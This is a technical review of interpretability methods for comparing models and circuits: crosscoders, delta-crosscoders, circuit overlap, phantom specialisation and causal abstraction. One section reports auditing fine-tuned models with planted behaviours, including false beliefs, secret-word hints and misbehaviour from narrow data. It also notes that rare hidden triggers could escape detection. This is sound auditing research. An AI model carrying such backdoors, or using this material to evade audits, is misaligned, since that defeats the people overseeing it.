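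BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that a shared latent that lowers each model's loss by 0.6 lowers the total loss by 1.2, more than an exclusive latent that lowers one model's loss by 1. When they gave each model its own limit on active latents, they got more chat-only latents, but more of these were decoupled, and the number of genuinely chat-specific ones didn't rise.

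Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide a crosscoder's dictionary in advance into shared latents and latents reserved for each model. A reserved latent has no direction in the other model, so it can't become shared. They first tested this design, the dedicated feature crosscoder, on artificial activations with 2,048 known features, 51 of which were exclusive to each model. Every design they tried learned the exclusive features later than the shared ones, but the dedicated feature crosscoder had the shortest delay. It also recovered more exclusive features than the other designs, especially when the dictionary was too small for every feature, though it usually mislabelled more shared features as exclusive.

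The researchers then compared models with different architectures, starting with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Earlier work had suggested that Qwen's answers would favour the Chinese Communist Party's positions, so they looked for this difference and found a latent for it among those reserved for Qwen. Amplifying the latent made Qwen produce propaganda, while suppressing it made Qwen answer more truthfully about Tiananmen Square, which it normally refuses to discuss. A latent reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Steering either model with the other's latent had almost no effect. A standard crosscoder found only a weaker version of the Communist Party latent.

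A second comparison revealed an unexpected difference, a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strongly amplifying this latent made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These successes came from a much longer list of features. Anthropic, which supported the project, warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of unique features, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of theirs didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They used automated descriptions to pick out potentially concerning features, then tested those by steering. This selection would have missed an important feature whose description sounded harmless.

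The results also varied between training runs. Across five runs with different seeds or numbers of reserved latents, the Party latent appeared every time and the American one four times. Narrower latents, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. A model may also have a concept even if the latent for it is exclusive to the other model. Llama, for example, may encode the Party's positions without having a direction that controls them in the same way.

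### When fine-tuning changes very little

The two narrow comparisons in Minder and colleagues' table, on medicine and reasoning, gave no exclusive latents with BatchTopK. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour while changing its activations only slightly and on few inputs, so a latent for such a change, like one for any rare feature, lowers the average loss very little.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, change both the objective and the data. They add a second loss, which measures how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two models' activations:

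delta loss = ‖(b − a) − Σ fᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)‖²

The sum includes only the 80% of latents that aren't set aside as shared. Suppose both models' activations have length 10, and fine-tuning adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.5 to one of them. That vector accounts for about 0.1% of the total squared length to be reconstructed under the ordinary loss, but it is the entire difference between the two models' activations. The delta loss therefore gives a small change much more weight on the tokens where it occurs, though it doesn't make those tokens more common.

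Kassem and colleagues have the original model answer half of a set of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then run both models on all the prompts and answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely than ordinary text to contain whatever fine-tuning changed, and they can be collected without knowing what the change was. These conversations supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

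They tested the method on ten models with a planted behaviour. Some had been trained to treat a false claim as true, and one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it. Others had been trained on narrow data, such as risky financial advice, and behaved badly in general as a result. For each model, they examined the three latents most exclusive to the fine-tuned version, and they report that steering with such latents reliably induced or suppressed the planted behaviour. The method did better than other methods based on sparse dictionaries and about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which doesn't use a dictionary. So far, the dictionary seems to have no advantage in finding a planted change, though it may make the change easier to describe.

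By default, Kassem and colleagues also included the fine-tuning data when it was available, which a researcher auditing someone else's model might not have. They report that omitting it didn't change the results qualitatively. A hidden trigger would be a harder test. If a model misbehaves only on prompts containing a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, 100,000 answers would have about a 10% chance of including at least one example. Neither the new loss nor the model's own answers would help unless the researcher had some idea of the trigger.

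Another approach is to fine-tune a sparse autoencoder that was trained on the original model and see how its features change, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*.

### New features and new uses of old ones

A model can also change by using an old feature on new inputs. In their penalty-based crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent with almost identical directions. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models seemed to represent the same concept in the same way but use it on different inputs. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an existing one that fires in new places.

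A crosscoder trained on one layer shows what the two models represent at that layer, but not which components computed it. Comparing the two models' circuits gives more direct evidence about the computation.

### From writing in order to filling in blanks

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares circuits in autoregressive models before and after they were retrained as masked diffusion models, an unusually large change in training. An autoregressive model generates one token at a time, using only the text so far. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. The paper studies two existing diffusion models, Dream (retrained from Qwen2.5-7B) and DiffuLLaMA (retrained from LLaMA-2-7B).

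Kong and colleagues used four tasks. In the Mary-and-John task, and in one that asks for a year later than a given year, the model can work out the answer from the preceding text. Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, and filling in a missing phrase both depend more on the whole sequence. For each task and pair of models, they took 500 prompts that both models answered correctly and kept the 1,000 connections with the largest attribution scores in each model. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the two sets, along with the average layer at which each model's important components lay:

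| Task | Qwen to Dream: similarity | Average layer | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: similarity | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Qwen and Dream shared about 324 of their 1,000 connections on the Mary-and-John task (a similarity of 0.193) and about 16 on Countdown. Removing the shared connections on the Mary-and-John task reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of the others left it at 92.4%. The retrained model therefore seems to have kept an important part of the old mechanism.

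Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves old mechanisms where they suit the task and reorganises them where the model needs the whole sequence. The average layer of the important components supports this better than the similarities do. In both pairs, that average moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier on the two whole-sequence tasks, compared with 4 to 6 layers earlier on the year task and slightly later on the Mary-and-John task. But the similarity between Qwen and Dream was higher on the missing-phrase task than on the Mary-and-John task. The developers also introduced filling in blanks and new training data at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

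The choice of prompts limits what the study could find. Ranking connections over 500 prompts would hide a mechanism that either model uses on only a few of them. On Countdown, Dream solved 47.7% of the prompts, Qwen solved 23.6%, and both solved 20.3%. The analysis used only prompts that both models solved, so it left out the 27% that only Dream solved, where a new mechanism would be most likely to appear.

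## When two circuits are really one mechanism

Kong and colleagues treated low overlap between two models' circuits as a sign that retraining had reorganised a mechanism. Clustering methods and anomaly detectors often depend on a similar inference, that a network using different parts is computing something different. This inference can fail because a network can do the same job with different parts, or different jobs with the same parts.

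### Three kinds of sameness

Suppose a circuit has two inputs, p and q, and must switch its output on when exactly one of them is on. Logicians call this function XOR. Here are four circuits that compute it, each with two intermediate units:

| Circuit | Units used | One unit is on if | The other is on if | Output is on if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | p or q is on | both are on | only the "or" unit is on |
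| B | 3 and 4 | p or q is on | both are on | only the "or" unit is on |
| C | 1 and 2 | only p is on | only q is on | either unit is on |
| D | 1 and 2 | p or q is on | both are on | the units differ |

All four give the right output for every input, so their ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them.

Circuits A and B share no units but carry out the same computation in different places, so measuring the overlap between their components would wrongly class them as different mechanisms. It would also wrongly class A and C as one mechanism, because they use the same units for different computations.

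Circuits A and D are harder to classify. Their units compute the same things, and only the final rule differs. The two rules agree on every real input, because the "both" unit is never on without the "or" unit. A researcher can distinguish the circuits with an interchange intervention, by running each one with both inputs on and replacing the "or" unit's value with its value from a run with both inputs off. Circuit A's output stays off, while circuit D's switches on. Whether A and D count as one mechanism depends on whether the description has to cover states that no input produces, as it does if someone plans to edit the network.

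### Different circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether language models use different circuits for rare and common words. In their main task, which was copying, a prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The rule is the same whichever words appear.

They sorted words by frequency in the models' training data and used four bands, each covering a 3.5-fold range. They matched the bands for word length and added a control set that drew on all four. For each of these five conditions, they generated three independent sets of prompts. They then found a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Their method, ACDC, goes through a model's connections and removes each one that barely affects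 the output.

The circuits seemed specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, only 15% of the connections found in any circuit appeared in all five conditions.

The picture changed when the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands. The table shows overlap as Jaccard similarity, and accuracy with everything outside the circuit ablated:

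| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for the same band shared few connections, and circuits for different bands shared only slightly fewer. Yet the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. In the four larger models, a full circuit was more accurate than the connections common to all five conditions alone, and the connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of that gain.

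They attribute the differences to redundancy. If either of two routes can carry the same information, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first but must then keep the other. A small change in the prompts can affect which route it keeps.

One of their tests is less convincing than it looks. They started with the connections common to all conditions and added those they describe as specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others. But the 76-point gain closes the entire gap between the common connections and the full circuit, and a separate analysis attributes nearly all of that gap to connections that most conditions share. The added set therefore probably included some of those shared connections, so the transfer of whole circuits is better evidence.

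Transfer was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common bands, while circuits for the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones.

### Exchanging activations

They also replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with the stream from a second prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then gave the second prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time. Success rates for exchanges between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

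These figures come from the layer where the exchange worked best, which was in or near the last quarter of the network. By then the stream may already contain the finished answer. The test shows that the model represents answers the same way for rare and common words, but it can't show that the model computed them by the same steps.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it had to use a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and scored 58% on each other's prompts when choosing between the two rules'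 answers.

A smaller study of grammar gave results similar to those from the copying task. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a rare or common noun. Circuits scored between 0.2 and 1.9 points better on their own frequency band than on others, and the difference was statistically significant in only one model. The uneven transfer reversed direction in four of the five models, so it doesn't seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

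Predictions did stabilise later for rarer words, typically 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The cause is unclear.

### Claims about rare inputs

In Pythia-1.4b, an overlap of 0.37 between a circuit for common inputs and one for rare inputs would be almost no evidence of a separate rare mechanism, because two circuits for the same kind of input have an overlap of 0.39. The problem is likely to be worse for truly rare inputs, because a rare group may have only ten prompts for finding a circuit, while each band had 1,050.

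This problem can go unnoticed because many studies test a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five conditions this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than with the selected connections alone. Two incomplete circuits could therefore both seem to work on every input.

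The copying experiment also doesn't rule out rare mechanisms. It tested rare words, which the model can process in the usual way. The transfer test could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. If a model used a separate mechanism on 1% of the prompts in a band, losing it would lower accuracy by at most one point, too little for the test to detect reliably. The circuits also consist of connections between whole components, so the study could miss differences in the signals those connections carry, like the ones Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2.

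### Consistent or specific, but not both

The unit of analysis affects how similar circuits look. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured the consistency and specificity of circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, the Mary-and-John task and science questions. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur from one prompt to the next, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

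For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit contained every unit selected for at least half of the prompts. These are the results with one of their two attribution methods:

| Unit | Median share of a prompt's units that are in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
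|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs recur across prompts, but removing one task's circuit damages another task almost as much as the task it came from. Much of the overlap between circuits comes from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLPs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also found every MLP in every task's circuit. Shared components are weak evidence that two tasks share a mechanism, because the network may need those components for almost everything.

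Neurons do distinguish tasks, but two prompts for the same task mostly use different neurons. A bag of heuristics would produce this pattern in arithmetic, since each sum would use different rules. Comparing heads and MLPs could therefore miss a rare mechanism, and comparing neurons could make nearly every input seem to have its own mechanism. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, SAE latents behaved much like neurons.

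The attribution method matters even more. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when both came from the method in the table. A researcher who used one method for common inputs and another for rare ones would mostly be measuring the difference between the methods.

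### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits for the same task by finding one circuit, then searching again with a penalty for reusing its connections. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit produced the right name every time. On eight other benchmark tasks, they found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5% to 11% and were at least 91% accurate.

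Repeating the search 20 times on the Mary-and-John task produced circuits with only 11 connections in common. Three of these form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and this chain alone can do the task with 86.7% accuracy. None of the three supplies the queries and keys that determine where the head attends, so the head probably gives every token similar weight. It may then distinguish the names only because John's appears twice. That shortcut would work on these prompts, but the intact network may find the answer another way.

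Even these three connections weren't essential to every solution. A search that excluded them failed when the prompts mixed both name orders, but succeeded when each order had its own circuit.

Chen and colleagues' ablations cast doubt on their conclusion that several mechanisms are active in normal operation. Removing the 1,158-connection circuit leaves 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. A fully independent second mechanism should have kept working. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off, as was true of Bushnaq and colleagues' six-part circuit for "The princess lost".

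Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a network will have many circuits with little overlap. Their argument relies on how contributions add up. Suppose ten connections each add one point to the right answer, and the network gives that answer if the total is at least five. Any five connections are then enough, which gives 252 possible circuits, some with no connections in common. The network is better described as having one mechanism, the sum, with each circuit containing five of its ten terms.

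### Many explanations of a tiny network

A complete search can still leave many explanations of the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) enumerated every candidate in networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR perfectly. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit.

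One circuit can have many interpretations because a researcher has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is p + q, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "p or q" if 1 and 2 both count as on, but "p and q" if only 2 does, and both interpretations fit every input.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate variables under interchange interventions. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, each in several places, so a perfect score on this test didn't identify a unique algorithm or location.

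### Causal abstraction as a criterion

One reply is to compare circuits by the algorithms they implement instead of by their parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to define what it means for a system to implement a computation. A map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly groups all circuits that share an interpretation.

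By this criterion, circuits A and B at the start of the section are the same, and C and D differ from them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives an example of why the intervention matters. When a network has been trained on a simple equality task, we can't tell from its weights whether it implements a proposed algorithm.

The criterion depends on which maps researchers allow. A complicated enough map could do part of the computation itself and make an unrelated algorithm seem to fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines whether causal abstraction is enough by itself, and distinguishes definitions that restrict the map differently. *Parasite Features* (2026) lists several definitions of equivalence, some of which let the network encode a variable in a hidden form. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore run the same experiment and disagree about whether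 two circuits match.

The result also depends on which interventions researchers try. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a single swap that affects two circuits differently shows that they differ under the chosen map. Even if every swap so far has affected both circuits in the same way, they may still differ under one that nobody has tried.

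### Several valid descriptions

Another reply is that a network doesn't need a single correct description. Chen and colleagues treat each circuit they find as one of many valid realisations. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic version, in which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it. Philosophers of science have long accepted that different explanations can coexist when they serve different purposes or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues point out that their own competing explanations can't be reconciled this way, because they all answered the same question at the same level of detail.

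*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for whatever stays the same across training runs and conditions. An algorithm might stay the same while the components that carry it out change. The paper also distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does, since several accounts of its role can predict the same damage from ablating it.

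For rare mechanisms, the pragmatic view works well for predicting or preventing a behaviour, but less well for counting mechanisms, because the count depends on the level of description. A researcher could describe the sum of ten connections as ten contributions, 252 sufficient circuits or one addition. Anyone who claims that a network has a second mechanism therefore has to state the level at which the two differ and name an intervention that would affect them differently.

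### Checks for a claimed rare mechanism

Suppose a researcher believes that a network uses a rare mechanism on 10 of 1,000 inputs, and has found a circuit for those inputs. Four checks catch different errors.

Intervening on held-out inputs reveals when a circuit fits only the examples used to find it. The researcher could find the circuit on five of the ten inputs, then ablate it on the other five and on newly written inputs of the same kind. Li and Subramani also ablated random sets with the same number of heads and MLPs, because removing any large part of a network does some damage. Ablating the circuit should hurt performance on the rare inputs more than ablating a random set does, and more than it hurts performance on the common inputs.

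Exchanging circuits detects the phantom specialisation that Bayat Makou and colleagues found, where two samples of one mechanism look like two mechanisms. The researcher runs the rare inputs on the common circuit and the common inputs on the rare one, keeping only the selected connections. If the mechanisms are separate, both transfers should fail. If only one fails, the larger circuit may contain the smaller. Swapping activations at a layer before the answer is complete can also reveal a difference inside components that both circuits use.

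Comparing the result with random partitions, as Rai and colleagues did, reveals differences due to sampling. The random groups should contain ten common inputs each, because circuits from hundreds of inputs would be more stable, making the rare circuit look unusual by comparison. If 20 of 100 random groups transfer as badly as the rare group, the failed transfer is weak evidence of a separate mechanism.

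Repeating the analysis with other seeds and methods catches results that depend on one search or one set of choices. For a learned unit such as an SAE latent, this includes retraining the dictionary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and reports that circuit-level evidence didn't hold under reasonable changes to them. The researcher should choose the variations in advance, since it is easy to find a few settings that agree. Even for a real mechanism, the list of connections will probably change each time, but transfer between the same ten inputs and the rest should still fail.
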